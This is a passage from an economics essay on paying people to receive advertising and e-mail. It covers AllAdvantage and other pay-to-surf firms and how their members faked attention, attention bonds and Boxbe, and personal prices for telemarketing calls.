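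Giving the recipient only a small share of the fee is a drawback if the fee is supposed to compensate her. If she receives a tenth of a cent for five seconds of her time, which is worth 2.5 cents, she has almost no reason to open a message she would otherwise delete. A smaller share also does not reduce the harm done by each fee-seeking subscriber who still joins, because the sender pays the full fee for each one. The fraction of interested subscribers he needs is therefore still f / v.

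The rest of the money also has to go to someone. If it goes to the recipient's provider, the provider earns nine-tenths of a cent from every message to a false account and would lose that income by closing the account.

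## Pay-to-surf companies: recipients who collected the money without paying attention

Several years before Zmail, some companies tried paying people to receive advertising. The largest was AllAdvantage, a Californian company that opened in the spring of 1999. It gave its members part of the money it received from advertisers, and many members found ways to collect their share without looking at the advertisements.

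### Fifty cents an hour

Members installed the Viewbar, a strip about an inch high that showed changing advertisements at the bottom of the screen. Cox (1999), in *Ad-backed 'Get Paid To Surf the Web' Service Launched*, compared it to a time clock. The Viewbar credited members with 50 cents for every hour they spent online, up to 40 hours a month. By the end of the year the limit had fallen to 25 hours, or $12.50.

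Recruiting paid better than surfing. A member earned ten cents for each hour surfed by someone she had referred, and five cents for each hour surfed by people on the next four levels of referrals. The Seattle Times' *Pay-To-Surf Pyramid Schemes Abound* (1999) describes a graphic artist, Ron Streeter, whose group had grown to more than 10,000 people and whose latest monthly cheque was for $2,044.43.

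Most members earned much less. ClickZ's *AllAdvantage.com Tweaks Pay-for-Ad-Viewing Model, Angers Members* reports, based on the company's stock market filing, that people who used the service in the last quarter of 1999 made an average of $4.14 a month. By the end of January 2000, AllAdvantage had 5.3 million registered members, of whom 1.7 million were active.

The referral payments also gave members a reason to send spam. One member, lrjohnson, posted a sales pitch with a referral number to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list about micropayments. AllAdvantage's *Viewbar Agreement* (1999) allowed the company to close a spammer's account and cut off all the recruits below it. Members above the spammer would then lose their commissions too, which gave them a reason to discourage recruits from spamming.

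### Masking tape and moving mice

There are three ways people can take money for receiving advertisements without giving the advertiser what it hoped to buy. They can register accounts for people who don't exist. They can be real members who let the advertisements appear on their screens without looking at them. Or they can watch or listen, even carefully, with no intention of buying.

AllAdvantage's best-documented problem was members who collected the money without paying attention. Some covered the Viewbar with masking tape. Others downloaded a free program called FakeSurf, which moved the mouse while they were away, and The Seattle Times described college dormitories full of computers surfing unattended at night. In The Daily Princetonian's *Despite risk of University penalty, students earn money from Website* (2000), one Princeton student said she never clicked on a banner: "I just keep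 my browser on and get my $12.50 a month."

Members usually passed the mouse-moving program on to the people they had referred, according to another student. They profited from this because a recruit who faked 25 hours earned $12.50 for himself and $2.50 for the member who had referred him.

One of AllAdvantage's rules made faking more profitable for recruiters. A member earned commission on each recruit's hours only up to the number of hours she surfed herself. Suppose she has 100 direct recruits who each surf for 25 hours. Every hour she surfs then earns her 50 cents for herself and $10 in commission. The rule was presumably meant to keep recruiters in front of the advertisements, but it let this member earn 21 times as much per hour from leaving a mouse program running as a member without recruits would.

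### What AllAdvantage did about it

The agreement allowed one account per member and one per computer. It required the whole Viewbar to be visible and allowed the clock to stop after three minutes without activity. Members who faked surfing could lose their accounts and their earnings, and the company reserved the right to publish their names.

The three-minute rule worked against members who left the browser open and walked away, but a program that moved the mouse every two minutes defeated it. The Cavalier Daily's *New advertising technique pays off for internet junkies* (2000) reports that AllAdvantage released a new Viewbar on 5 February 2000 that could detect fake surfing, and closed the accounts of members it had caught. One of the banned students approved of the measure but still called AllAdvantage "a scam for advertisers", because it could not guarantee that anyone would see the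 advertisements. Software that tracks the mouse can't detect whether a member has covered the advertisements at the bottom of the screen with masking tape or learned to ignore them.

Fraud detection also led to a dispute. According to InternetNews' *All Over at AllAdvantage* (2001), many members said the company routinely cancelled honest accounts for supposed fraud to avoid paying them. The company denied it, but a firm that keeps the money whenever it finds fraud gains from finding too much. Outsiders could not settle the dispute because members had no independent record of their hours.

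### How much of the loss was cheating?

AllAdvantage paid its members $32.7 million from December 1999 to March 2000 and took in only $9.1 million from businesses, according to E-Commerce Times (2000). The company closed its service in February 2001 and blamed changes in the advertising and capital markets.

Advertising prices fell too late to explain those four months. *AllAdvantage*, a Stanford business school case (Hellmann, Mariani and Spenner, 2001), dates the drop to the spring of 2000, when technology shares also fell. American online advertising revenue still rose 10 percent in the first quarter of that year, to nearly $2 billion, according to the trade group IAB (2000).

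Cheating probably does not explain most of the loss either. To account for the whole $23.6 million gap, cheats would have had to collect 72 percent of AllAdvantage's payments, assuming advertising income stayed the same. At the average payment of $4.14 a month, about one active member in four would have had to fake the full 25 hours, or one in seven if every faked hour also earned the maximum commission for recruiters. A company official told The Daily Princetonian that the true figure was "a tiny, minuscule percentage". He had reason to play it down, and nobody published a count, so cheating may well have cost millions.

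Low income from each advertisement was a bigger problem. The company's chief executive, Jim Jorgensen, calculated that an hour of surfing cost at most 80 cents, including commissions, or $4 per thousand advertisements at about 200 an hour. The Seattle Times reported that AllAdvantage sold an hour's advertisements for $4 to $12, which would have left a large profit. But the company delivered over six billion advertisements in January 2000. If that was a typical month, it took in about 38 cents per thousand and paid members about $1.36. Even if the newspaper's range was really a price per thousand, that income was less than a tenth of the lowest price.

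This average includes space that AllAdvantage never sold. Jorgensen admitted as much in October 1999, according to *Making Cash Surfing the Net in Multilevel Marketing Format a Hit*, a summary of an MSNBC report: "We get members at Internet speed, and we sell ads over the phone." Much of the early loss was also intentional. Hellmann and colleagues say that the banks preparing the company's share offering pushed it towards a plan to spend $600 million over three years before making a profit.

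Advertisers' low opinion of the audience may also explain some of the low income. In the same MSNBC report, the analyst Rob Enderle argued that paying cash "lowers the quality of the user to the advertiser". If advertisers expect half the members to ignore the Viewbar, they should offer about half as much for each display. The company then loses money because of inattention even if it never catches a cheat, and the loss appears in its accounts only as a low advertising price. The available figures don't separate this discount from unsold space.

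Advertisers' experience was mixed. Omaha Steaks told The Seattle Times it was "just thrilled" with 59 new customers in about three months, though it is hard to say whether that was a lot without knowing how many advertisements it bought. The retailer DVD Express paid only a percentage of sales. This protected it from members who never looked at the advertisements, but AllAdvantage still owed those members 50 cents an hour.

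The weaker advertising market then made recovery harder. Christie (2000), in *Online advertising slows*, reports that revenue still grew by 8.8 percent in the second quarter, but ten sites took 71 percent of it. Although banners' share of online advertising fell from 59 to 50 percent in a year, total spending more than doubled, so spending on banners still almost doubled, to roughly $1.06 billion. Smaller sellers could have been in trouble even while the market grew.

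AllAdvantage cut the monthly limit to 15 hours in June 2000, at 53 cents an hour, then abandoned its share offering and laid off 60 people. It later offered sweepstakes entries as an alternative to cash. A competitor, mValue, had already stopped paying 50 cents an hour and offered entries for a $1 million giveaway instead. InternetNews' *mValue Dead in the Water* (2000) reports that mValue closed that October.

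A sweepstake limits what cheating can cost the company. If the prize is fixed, 1,000 false entries cost the company nothing extra, though they reduce every honest member's chance of winning. Sharing a percentage of advertising revenue among members has a similar effect. Suppose members are due $20 for 100 hours of real surfing, or 20 cents an hour. If others add 300 faked hours, the company still pays $20, but the rate falls to five cents an hour and the cheats' money comes from the honest members' share.

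### FreeWebStuff.com and the cost of checking late

FreeWebStuff.com, which opened on 5 June 2000, faced invented recipients on a much larger scale. Users of its modified web browser saw advertisements and earned 50 cents of credit an hour towards prizes such as notebook computers and exercise equipment. About 3,000 people registered in the first 15 days. The company then replaced the prizes with Flooz, an online currency that many web shops accepted. Mainelli (2000) reports that registrations reached 10,000 by 25 June and 65,000 in the first week of July.

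The company's spokesman, Bill Johnson, estimated that only 9,500 people were behind those 65,000 registrations, or about seven accounts each. Some found ways to register hundreds. They exchanged advice and set up websites explaining how to cheat. FreeWebStuff.com paid out nearly $315,000 in its last week and suspended operations on 10 July. Mainelli called the culprits hackers, but a comment on a copy of the article at attrition.org points out that anyone could create a false registration without breaking into anything.

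The change of reward from a notebook computer to Flooz probably made false accounts more attractive. At 50 cents an hour, a $1,500 computer would take 3,000 hours to earn, so an account with ten hours of credit was nearly worthless. With Flooz, the same account held $5 that its owner could spend immediately.

FreeWebStuff.com checked registrations only when people claimed their earnings. By then it had already shown the accounts advertisements and credited them with money. "We had no idea how large the cheater problem was," Johnson said.

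The late check also left too much work for the company's five technical support staff. If checking an account took five minutes, 65,000 accounts would keep all five busy for about 27 weeks. A company that checks at registration can put new applicants on a waiting list, but one that checks at payout must either pay quickly and miss some cheats, or delay payment to honest members who have already done what it asked.

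Cheats had little to lose from a rejected claim. If a false account costs ten cents to set up and collects $5 of credit, it is worth creating when the chance of passing the check is above 2 percent. Checking earlier would not change those odds if the check were equally easy to pass, but the company could have limited the number of accounts waiting to be checked. FreeWebStuff.com hired several of the people it accused of cheating to help stop the others, but this did not work.

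AllAdvantage also didn't require an American member's Social Security number until her earnings reached $250. A member without recruits earned at most $12.50 a month, or $150 a year, so a person with several small accounts might never have to provide one. However, the company sent cheques only to street addresses, not post office boxes, which made it harder to collect on hundreds of accounts.

Stricter checks at registration might also drive away the recipients advertisers want most. Harry Wolhandler, a market researcher whom Mainelli interviewed, doubted that the most desirable users would give up personal information to earn 50 cents an hour. The users who stayed would be real people but might be the least likely to buy.

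### From opening e-mail to completing tasks

Paid-to-read e-mail services paid by the message instead of by the hour. In 1999 they offered between eight cents and $2.50 for reading a targeted advertisement, according to The Register's *Get paid to be spammed*. The service can record that a message was open but not whether anyone read it, so someone who closes an eight-cent message after five seconds earns money at a rate of $57.60 an hour.

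Later services paid recipients for clicks, which were easier to observe. Finding and following a link takes a little attention, but a click does not show interest when the recipient is paid for it. Some services did not even require a click. *Auto-Surfing* (2006), a notice from the SEC, the American securities regulator, describes an industry that sold traffic to websites and paid its members while pages changed automatically.

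In many paid-to-click programmes, it was no longer clear that advertisers were paying. Members bought a membership or a package of advertising, then clicked on a set number of advertisements a day. The SEC (2017) warned that these programmes might have almost no other revenue and could be Ponzi schemes, which pay existing members with new members' money. Such a programme can collect money even if nobody looks at the advertisements, because its income comes from the members who click on them.

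Other companies paid for tasks. Someone writing for CashSurfers, a pay-to-surf site founded in 1999, conceded in a comment on Techdirt's *Get Paid To Surf Schemes Just As Sleazy The Second Time Around* that the site's advertising bar didn't pay much. Members could earn more by completing offers, such as signing up for a credit card. A single offer could pay $32, which would have taken 64 hours of surfing at AllAdvantage's rate. An application is much harder to fake than an hour of mouse movements, and the advertiser can check it before paying. But a member can still collect the $32 and never use the card.

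### Paid to attend a sales meeting

Companies that sell to other businesses now offer much larger payments for attention. In *Would You Read This For A $100 Amazon Gift Card?*, a MediaPost column from late 2025, a marketing executive describes daily e-mails offering gift cards for a meeting about the sender's products. The executive could make about $500 a week by accepting, but refuses to take the money without really intending to buy.

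The seller in such a meeting knows that the guest exists and can usually tell whether she is listening, but has a much harder time telling whether she might buy. Suppose a sale is worth $10,000 to the seller, and each meeting costs $100 for the gift card and $100 for an hour of the salesperson's time. The seller then breaks even with one sale in 50 meetings. Each guest who came only for the card costs the seller $200, twice what she receives.

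The gift card may attract the wrong people. A senior manager whose time is worth $300 an hour has no reason to attend a meeting for the card alone, while a junior colleague with no budget may find it generous. Scrupulous people like the columnist turn it down. The columnist assumes that paid meetings lead to sales about as often as unpaid ones, since companies would otherwise stop offering the cards. That is reasonable if the companies compare sales, but a company that only counts meetings would consider the cards a success.

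Someone who attends a timeshare presentation without planning to buy can still change their mind. Roger Baker, a reader of the column, once sat through one in New Orleans for free aquarium tickets. The presentation swayed his wife, but they were newly married and could not afford a timeshare, so the seller had no chance of a sale even with their full attention.

### Which countermeasures reach which behaviour

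| Countermeasure | Inventing recipients | Being present without attending | Attending without intending to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check before any credit | Stops accounts that fail the check | No effect | No effect |
| One account per person and computer | Makes extra accounts more expensive | No effect | No effect |
| Stopping the clock after three idle minutes | Stops accounts left idle, but not automated ones | Catches people who walk away, but not mouse programs or masking tape | No effect |
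| Detecting simulated surfing | Catches accounts run by known software | Catches mouse programs, but not masking tape | No effect |
| Monthly limit on pay | Limits the gain per account, which encourages opening more | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
| Paying for clicks | Adds work, unless software does the clicking | Requires a moment's attention | No effect |
| Live meeting | Stops it almost entirely | Makes it awkward and easy to notice | No effect |

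Paying recipients only after a sale would address all three behaviours, but it would also leave an honest recipient unpaid if she considered the offer carefully and declined. The seller may be unable to tell her apart from someone who came only for the gift card.

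## The attention bond: a deposit the recipient may keep or return

With an attention bond, a sender pays a deposit and gets it back unless the recipient decides, after reading the message, to keep it. By contrast, a company that gives out gift cards for sales meetings loses the money on everyone who attends, including those who become customers. *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2004) compares the attention bond with spam filters. Their 2006 paper also covers recipients who lie about which messages they want.

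### How the deposit works

Suppose Clara requires a five-cent deposit from strangers who email her. When Dev, a stranger, writes to her, her mail server holds the message and sends him the price. Dev deposits five cents with an escrow agency, a third party that holds money until somebody is entitled to it. Once the agency confirms the deposit, the server delivers the message. If Clara reads it and thinks it wasted her time, she claims the five cents. If she does nothing, the agency returns the money to Dev after a while. If she wants to hear from him again, she can add him to her whitelist of senders who don't have to put down a deposit.

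Loder and colleagues compare the deposit to a warranty, because the sender risks money on a message the recipient has not yet read. A misleading subject line won't help the sender get the deposit back, since the recipient reads the message before deciding whether to keep the money.

In BU Today's *How to kill spam dead in its tracks*, an interview from early 2006, Van Alstyne suggested a deposit of two cents, which the recipient could claim with a button in her e-mail program. He thought no spammer could afford to risk that much, while legitimate advertisers would gladly pay it for a moment of someone's time.

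Unlike in Zmail, the recipient has to claim the money. If opening a message and claiming the deposit takes 2.5 cents' worth of her time, as in the Zmail example, a two-cent deposit is not worth collecting. But she can click the button without reading the message. If that takes only a second, or half a cent's worth of her time, she gains 1.5 cents, and software could click it for her.

### Why a bond can beat a perfect filter

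As before, s and r are a message's value to its sender and its recipient, and c_s and c_r are the costs of sending and reading it. The sender knows s, but nobody knows r until the recipient has read the message. If the recipient asks for a deposit of b and always keeps it, the sender writes whenever s > c_s + b, and the recipient gains r − c_r + b. If she keeps only half of the deposits, a ten-cent deposit has the same effect on senders as a five-cent deposit that she always keeps.

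Loder and colleagues compare the bond with an imaginary filter that costs nothing and never makes a mistake. Even this filter discards messages that the recipient would gladly read if paid, so the bond can do better than the filter.

In this example, all amounts are in cents. Sending is free, and s is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Reading costs 3, and r is equally likely to be anything from −4 to 6, with an average of 1. The perfect filter lets through the 30 percent of messages for which r is above 3. These are worth an average of 5 to the senders and 1.5 to the recipient after her reading cost. The total gain per potential message, including those that never arrive, is 1.95, of which the recipient gets 0.45.

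If the recipient drops the filter and asks for a bond of 6, which she always keeps, senders write only when s is above 6. The total gain is then 2.4, and she gets 1.6 of it. A message worth 9 to the sender and 1 to her, which the filter would discard, now brings the sender a gain of 3 and her a gain of 4.

The filter does better when r, a message's value to the recipient, varies a lot. If r ranges from −19 to 21, the average is still 1, but the filter lets through 45 percent of messages, and these are worth 9 on average to the recipient after subtracting the effort of reading them. The total gain is 6.3 per potential message. The bond still yields only 2.4, because senders who don't know r can't take it into account.

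The example assumes that s and r are unrelated. For advertising, they often rise together, since the seller gains when the recipient finds something to buy. A bond would then remove more of the messages she doesn't want. For a fraudster's message, s is high because r is very low, and a bond helps much less.

### How much to ask for

A recipient who wants to gain as much as possible should ask for

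b = ½ × [(highest s − c_s) − (average r − c_r)]

which is half of the difference between the highest net value to a sender and the average net value to her. In the example, this is half of 10 − (−2), or 6. Her gain per message is b − 2, so she gains nothing if she asks for 2. She also gains nothing if she asks for 10, because nobody writes. The best price for her is halfway between.

The bond that maximises the total gain is

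b = c_r − average r

or 2 in the example. This makes senders take account of the average cost of their messages to the recipient. It doesn't depend on s at all, whereas the recipient's own best price rises with what senders can afford.

| Bond | Share of messages sent | Senders' gain | Recipient's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 80% | 3.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
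| 6 | 40% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The gains are in cents per potential message and assume that the recipient keeps every bond. At a price of 6, the total gain is lower than if senders could write for free. The recipient stops all messages for which s is between 2 and 6, although on average these are worth 4 to their senders and cost her only 2. She is charging a monopoly price for her attention, accepting fewer messages because she makes more money that way. She can do this without lying, even if she reads every message carefully.

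Loder and colleagues concede that a government tax would be better in this respect, since the government could set it at 2. But the government would have to know the right amount for each recipient. The tax would also apply to mail between friends, so if one message in 20 comes from a stranger, it would affect 20 times as many messages as the bond.

When the average message is worth more to the recipient than her reading time, the socially best bond is negative, so she should pay strangers to write to her. That would tempt senders to write for the payment, just as a fee tempts recipients to collect messages they do not want. Loder and colleagues warn that senders who are sure of a subsidy might write less valuable messages.

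### One price for friends and advertisers

Clara has to set her price before she knows who will write, so a long-lost friend must put down the same deposit as an advertiser. She can treat them differently afterwards by keeping some deposits and returning others.

Suppose a recipient asks for a six-cent deposit. Advertisers gain at most 10 cents from a message, and each message costs her two cents on average. Former colleagues also gain at most 10 cents, but their messages are worth six cents to her after subtracting the cost of her reading time. By the first formula above, she should charge advertisers six cents on average and former colleagues two. She can do this by keeping every deposit from advertisers and one in three from former colleagues.

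So even a welcome sender can expect to lose some money, and may lose more than an unwelcome one. If a recruiter's message is also worth six cents to Clara, but up to 30 cents to the recruiter, her best average charge is 12 cents. Loder and colleagues show that welcome senders pay less than unwelcome ones only if the extra value of their messages to the recipient is greater than the difference between the most each kind of sender can gain. Here a recruiter's message is worth eight cents more to Clara than an advertiser's, but the most a recruiter can gain is 20 cents higher.

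### Recipients who pretend to want something else

When many recipients set their own bonds, senders can tell from the amounts who wants what. Suppose a seller of garden tools gains 40 cents from each message to a gardener, and a seller of fishing tackle gains 10 cents from each message to an angler. Gardeners ask for 40 cents and anglers for 10. Each seller then writes only to people whose bond equals his gain, and these are the people who want his messages. If all recipients are truthful, senders send all the useful messages and no useless ones.

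But an angler can also ask for 40 cents. Suppose a message about one's own hobby is worth five cents, a message about the other hobby is worth nothing, and reading either costs three cents. Each recipient gets one message and keeps the deposit. An honest angler gains 12 cents, which is the 10-cent deposit plus five for the message, less three for reading. An angler who poses as a gardener gains 37 cents, which is the 40-cent deposit less three for reading.

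If there are 100 gardeners and 100 anglers, and all the anglers claim to be gardeners, half of the tool seller's messages go to people who will never buy a spade. An average message is now worth 20 cents to him, so he won't risk a 40-cent deposit. To keep him, the real gardeners have to lower their price to 20 cents, and the anglers copy them. An angler still gains 17 cents, more than by being honest. The tackle seller can't find any anglers, and he can't afford to put down 20 cents for each of the 200 supposed gardeners to reach the 100 who fish. Each false claim causes a total loss of 15 cents, because it prevents a message that would have produced a gain of 12 cents and wastes 3 cents' worth of reading time on another.

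The gardeners can keep the anglers out with what Loder and colleagues call a limit bond, a price so low that nobody gains by copying it. An angler loses a message worth five cents and a bond worth 10 if she poses as a gardener, so gardeners have to ask for slightly less than 15. In general, with b for the impostor's honest bond, r for the value of the message she would miss, and b′ for the bond she could copy, lying does not pay if

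b′ < b + r.

A limit bond wastes nothing, because it only leaves more of the gain to the sender. But gardeners may not want to use it. With a limit bond of just under 15 cents, a gardener gains about 17 cents. She gains 22 cents if she shares the 20-cent pool with the anglers, so she will put up with them.

If the tool seller gained only 12 cents from each gardener, no limit bond would be necessary. An angler who posed as a gardener would raise her bond by two cents but lose a message worth five. Loder and colleagues prove that for some values like these, each recipient does best by telling the truth whatever the others do, and the total gain is then as large as possible. For other values, one group can profit at the expense of another.

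The anglers like messages about fishing, so they have something to lose. The model mostly leaves out people who dislike all the messages, because without bonds they would have no reason to take part. Loder and colleagues note that bonds can attract such people. They argue that paying these newcomers does not in itself reduce the total gain, since a pool of recipients can't rationally ask for so much that the sender leaves. But the time newcomers spend reading can reduce it.

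People who join only to collect bonds could greatly reduce the gain from the tool seller's messages. A newcomer with no hobby gains whenever the bond is more than the three cents it costs her to read a message. If nobody keeps newcomers out, they will join until the seller can afford a bond of only three cents per message. He will then be writing to about 1,333 people, 1,233 of whom have no interest in gardening. Those 1,233 spend about $37 worth of time reading his messages, while his total gain from the 100 gardeners, before paying any bonds, is $40.

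To exclude these newcomers, gardeners would have to ask for less than three cents. If the newcomers use software to run 1,000 accounts, as in the Zmail example, and claiming each payment costs them 0.012 cents, the limit bond falls to 0.012 cents, which would be too little to compensate anyone for reading.

Flexible bonds have an advantage over Zmail's fixed fee. In the newsletter example, the 301st fee-seeking subscriber made the company stop writing. With bonds, the recipients could lower their price from 50 cents to just under 49.9 cents and keep the newsletter. But they would have to do so before the company gave up, and none of them knows how many others are pretending to be interested.

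### Why a recipient might give the money back

Clara already has the message when she decides whether to return the deposit. She can keep the five cents and still put Dev on her whitelist. Losing five cents won't stop Dev from writing to her again if he expects to gain another 50 cents by doing so. If all recipients reason like this, the bond becomes an ordinary fee, which also deters people with welcome messages. Loder and colleagues suggest four reasons why a recipient might return the money to a sender she likes: signalling a match, reputation, competition and repeated exchange. Someone who has no interest in the sender may not care about any of them.

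Clara can return the deposit to show Dev that she wants to keep corresponding. This is useful if he suspects that many people who ask for five cents only want the money. A recipient who only wants the fee has no relationship to protect, so she keeps the deposit. Dev can then avoid her, but he has already lost five cents. She could also imitate Clara by returning the first deposit and keeping the next ten. Clara's refund is more convincing if she also whitelists Dev, because she then gives up his later deposits.

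Clara may also want a reputation for returning deposits. Suppose a sender expects to gain three cents from a message that requires a five-cent deposit. He loses money if recipients always keep the deposit, but he comes out ahead on average if they keep fewer than three in five. If refunds are public, generous recipients will hear from senders like him. A fee-seeking recipient might also return some deposits, to attract more that she can keep. Or she might ignore her reputation. If a new account receives 30 deposits of five cents before senders notice that she keeps them all, she earns $1.50 and can replace the account for ten cents.

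Competition might do more to restrain a fee-seeking recipient. If a consultant has time to write to only ten of 50 equally suitable people, he will choose those who ask for the smallest deposits. Someone who expects to gain two cents from his message would accept it without a deposit, and might even pay him a cent to write. A fee-seeking recipient gains nothing unless she keeps a deposit, so interested recipients can always underbid her. But this works only if the sender has to choose, and a company that mails everybody automatically can write to all 50.

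Finally, people who write to each other regularly, such as colleagues, could demand deposits from each other. If handling the money is a nuisance, they will probably whitelist each other instead. That reason to forgo bonds doesn't apply to someone who collects deposits from advertisers and never writes to them.

### Bonds compared with stamps

Unlike a stamp, a bond can be refunded. Joseph and Thevaranjan compared the two for marketers and found that bonds let marketers in more categories take part and gave each of them a higher profit. They were surprised to find that bonds also led to less unwanted mail. Once everyone's expectations are correct, only the bond is self-enforcing, meaning it can survive without regulation.

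A bond can both admit more marketers and stop more spam than a stamp can. Suppose a marketer earns half a cent per message, and 10 percent of recipients complain. He can't afford a one-cent stamp, but with a two-cent bond he loses only 0.2 cents per message on average. A spammer who earns 1.5 cents per message can afford the stamp. If 90 percent of his recipients complain, the two-cent bond costs him an average of 1.8 cents per message, and he has to stop.

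This depends on honest complaints. If the forfeited money goes to recipients, and one in five claims every deposit, the welcome marketer's average loss rises to 0.56 cents per message, which is more than he earns. This doesn't count the sales he fails to make to those recipients. If all recipients claim every deposit, he loses two cents per message, twice the price of the stamp. Sending the money to someone else, as Loder and colleagues also suggest, would remove the motive for such claims.

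### Levine's objections and the replies

John Levine, on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, accuses the supporters of attention bonds of assuming that criminals will follow the rules. Criminals could trick people into sending them deposits, and Levine also expects fake banks to issue bonds that they "cheerfully verify but never pay". Every recipient's bank would therefore need to know which other banks to trust. A central registry could provide a list, but it would be a chokepoint. Separate agreements between banks all over the world would be painful to negotiate.

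In their 2004 paper, Loder and colleagues acknowledge that viruses might transfer money without the owner's knowledge, and that the escrow agencies might need a network to settle accounts with each other. They think bonds would move the contest with spammers from filtering to cryptography, where defenders have been stronger. Recipients can use cryptography to verify that a particular bank issued a bond, but not that the bank will pay or that nobody tricked the sender into writing.

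Levine also doubts that anyone could handle so many payments cheaply. PayPal then processed about 500,000 a day, and even if only one e-mail in a hundred carried a bond, the system would need about a thousand times that capacity. The bonds on spam would probably be fake, and checking them would cost nearly as much as checking real ones but produce no income. The economists had pointed out that telephone companies bill by the second, but Levine replies that the telephone companies' settlement system is expensive and that there are far more internet providers than telephone companies. Loder and colleagues agree that the costs matter. They say a transaction must cost a fraction of what direct mail does, which they put at 31 to 37 cents for a simple postcard. For a two-cent bond, the transaction cost would have to be much lower still.

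A friend of Levine's argued that a payment system would need a reliable way to identify senders, and that reputation systems could use the same identification to deal with spam more directly. Loder and colleagues answer this well. They also want reliable identification, but a sender can easily replace even a perfectly verifiable name. Without a charge for access, newcomers must somehow earn trust before they can reach people. The same argument applies to the reputations of recipients.

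Levine's most serious objection may be that bonds would exclude people in poor countries. A two-dollar deposit could be a large part of a week's spending money for a student in Iraq or someone at an internet café in Ghana, who may not have a bank account. Van Alstyne's deposit would be two cents, and the sender could reuse it if the recipient didn't claim it. In the interview with BU Today, Van Alstyne proposed that newcomers without a deposit could pass a test and download some software. Their message would then go through, and they would get an account that advertisers could pay into. This would help the student, but anyone else who passed the test would also get an account for collecting deposits.

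Hijacked computers remain a problem. *Curing Spam* (Van Alstyne, 2007) repeated the argument that an imperfect market could create more value than a perfect filter. *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* (Lim, 2008) called this a strong case but said hijacked machines might make it infeasible. The danger could be greater than under Zmail because recipients set their own prices. A criminal who charged two dollars per message could take $200 a day from the owner of an infected computer, even with a daily limit of 100 messages. A daily limit on the total deposit would prevent this.

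### What became of Boxbe's paid messages

Levine had argued with Loder about attention bonds at a conference on spam, but doubted he had convinced Loder. Loder and Corbett Barr later founded Boxbe, the service that let members charge strangers for e-mail, which opened around the end of 2006. According to MediaPost's *Around the Net*, members could charge as little as three cents and would get 75 percent of what advertisers paid. Barr said the company was arranging agreements with a wide range of well-known brands.

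TechByter's *How much do your eyeballs cost?* (2007) reports Boxbe's claim that some big companies would pay 15 cents to have someone open an e-mail, of which the member would receive 11.25 cents. At five seconds per message, a member would earn $81 an hour, so Boxbe had good reason to make members acknowledge each one. Friends and relatives could send messages for free by filling in a form that only a human could read.

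In the 2004 design, the sender got his money back unless the recipient claimed it, but a Boxbe member who acknowledged a message and did nothing more apparently kept the money. *Get Paid to Read E-Mail* (2007) describes the refund as a choice the member could make, which was useful for messages from charities. Boxbe's charge was closer to an ordinary fee than to the bond in Loder's papers.

Very few advertisers paid. In late 2007, Loder told Computerworld that "not very much" money had changed hands and that "no one will ever get rich from using Boxbe" (*E-mail guest list service adds Yahoo, Outlook integration*). The company had instead started to promote its guest lists, which let in mail from people the member already knew. Loder said Boxbe needed many more members before advertisers would take it seriously.

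That explanation is plausible, because an advertiser who wants to reach a million people won't make special arrangements for a few thousand, and members have little reason to set a price if no advertiser pays it. Loder also conceded that the existing blacklists of spammers were "pretty good", so people didn't need Boxbe to get rid of most spam. According to *Around the Net*, maintaining a list of approved senders would take more time than deleting junk.

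Fee-seeking members don't seem to have caused the failure. There was too little money to attract them, so we can learn almost nothing from Boxbe about how they would have behaved if it had succeeded. They might have become a problem later under Boxbe's plans. Advertisers were to choose recipients by the interests listed in their profiles, and Loder hoped that members would add personal details and charge more. A member could then raise her income by claiming interests that advertisers would pay more to reach, much like the anglers who pose as gardeners. Loder told Computerworld that marketers would pay to deliver almost any message if they were assured of "an audience that cares", but a profile gives little assurance of that when members fill it in themselves and their earnings depend on it.

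Boxbe later dropped paid messages. In a notice to a stranger, Boxbe (2010) said that messages would wait in a lower-priority queue, and that the recipient would be more likely to see them if the sender was on her guest list. The notice did not include a price.

By then the company had found another way to earn money from marketers. In February 2010 it partnered with eDataSource, a firm that monitored consumers' inboxes so that marketers could compare their mailings with their competitors'. Daily Research News Online's *eDataSource Buys Boxbe to Extend Email Analytics* (2012) reports that eDataSource, which was tracking more than 800,000 inboxes, bought Boxbe in 2012 and made Loder its chief technology officer.

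## "Want to call me? Pay me": personal prices compared with a gatekeeper's price

Boxbe's members decided what a stranger had to pay to e-mail them. In October 2003, three years before the service opened, Yale professors Ayres and Nalebuff proposed a similar arrangement for the telephone in *Want to Call Me?*, a Wall Street Journal article. Each household would name a price for listening to sales calls, and its phone company would connect only the telemarketers who agreed to pay it. A price that each recipient sets for access to her own attention is a personal access price. The alternative is a price set by a gatekeeper, a company such as a broadcaster or phone company that controls access to many recipients.

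### Selling the right to be left alone

The US Do Not Call Registry, which bars most telemarketers from calling the numbers on it, had opened that June. Ayres and Nalebuff liked the registry because it made clear that households own the right to be left alone, but they objected that households could not sell this right. They proposed adding 21 words to the regulation so that a registered household could authorise an intermediary to connect calls that met the household's conditions. The household could charge more at some times of day, or press a button to waive the fee for a charity it liked.

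Businesses would pay households by the minute for calls, the reverse of a 900 number, where the caller pays the business. Either side could end the payments by hanging up. Ayres and Nalebuff expected businesses to take part because they already paid for attention. A full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal, for example, cost $180,000, or 10 cents a reader.

Telemarketers today pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), not the people they call, for access to the National Do Not Call Registry, the list of numbers they must avoid. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Announces Increased Telemarketer Fees to Access the National Do Not Call* (2026), the first five area codes are free, and qualifying charities and political callers can get the whole list free. The FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* reports 259 million active registrations at the end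 of September 2025. Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026) reports 2.6 million complaints for the year, most about illegal robocalls. Callers who ignore a ban would presumably ignore a price too, unless the phone company could recognise them and refuse to connect them.

### People who take calls for the money

Ayres and Funk (2003), in *Marketing Privacy*, worked out the legal details of the plan. They thought some people might sign up only for the money, and others might prolong calls or put the phone down without hanging up so the payments would continue.

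Ayres and Funk suggest several remedies. Telemarketers could make their pitches more interesting, or occasionally ask the listener to press a button. They could pay in kind, as time-share companies do when they offer a free weekend to people who might want to buy a similar property. They could also refuse to call anyone whose price seemed higher than necessary to compensate for the call.

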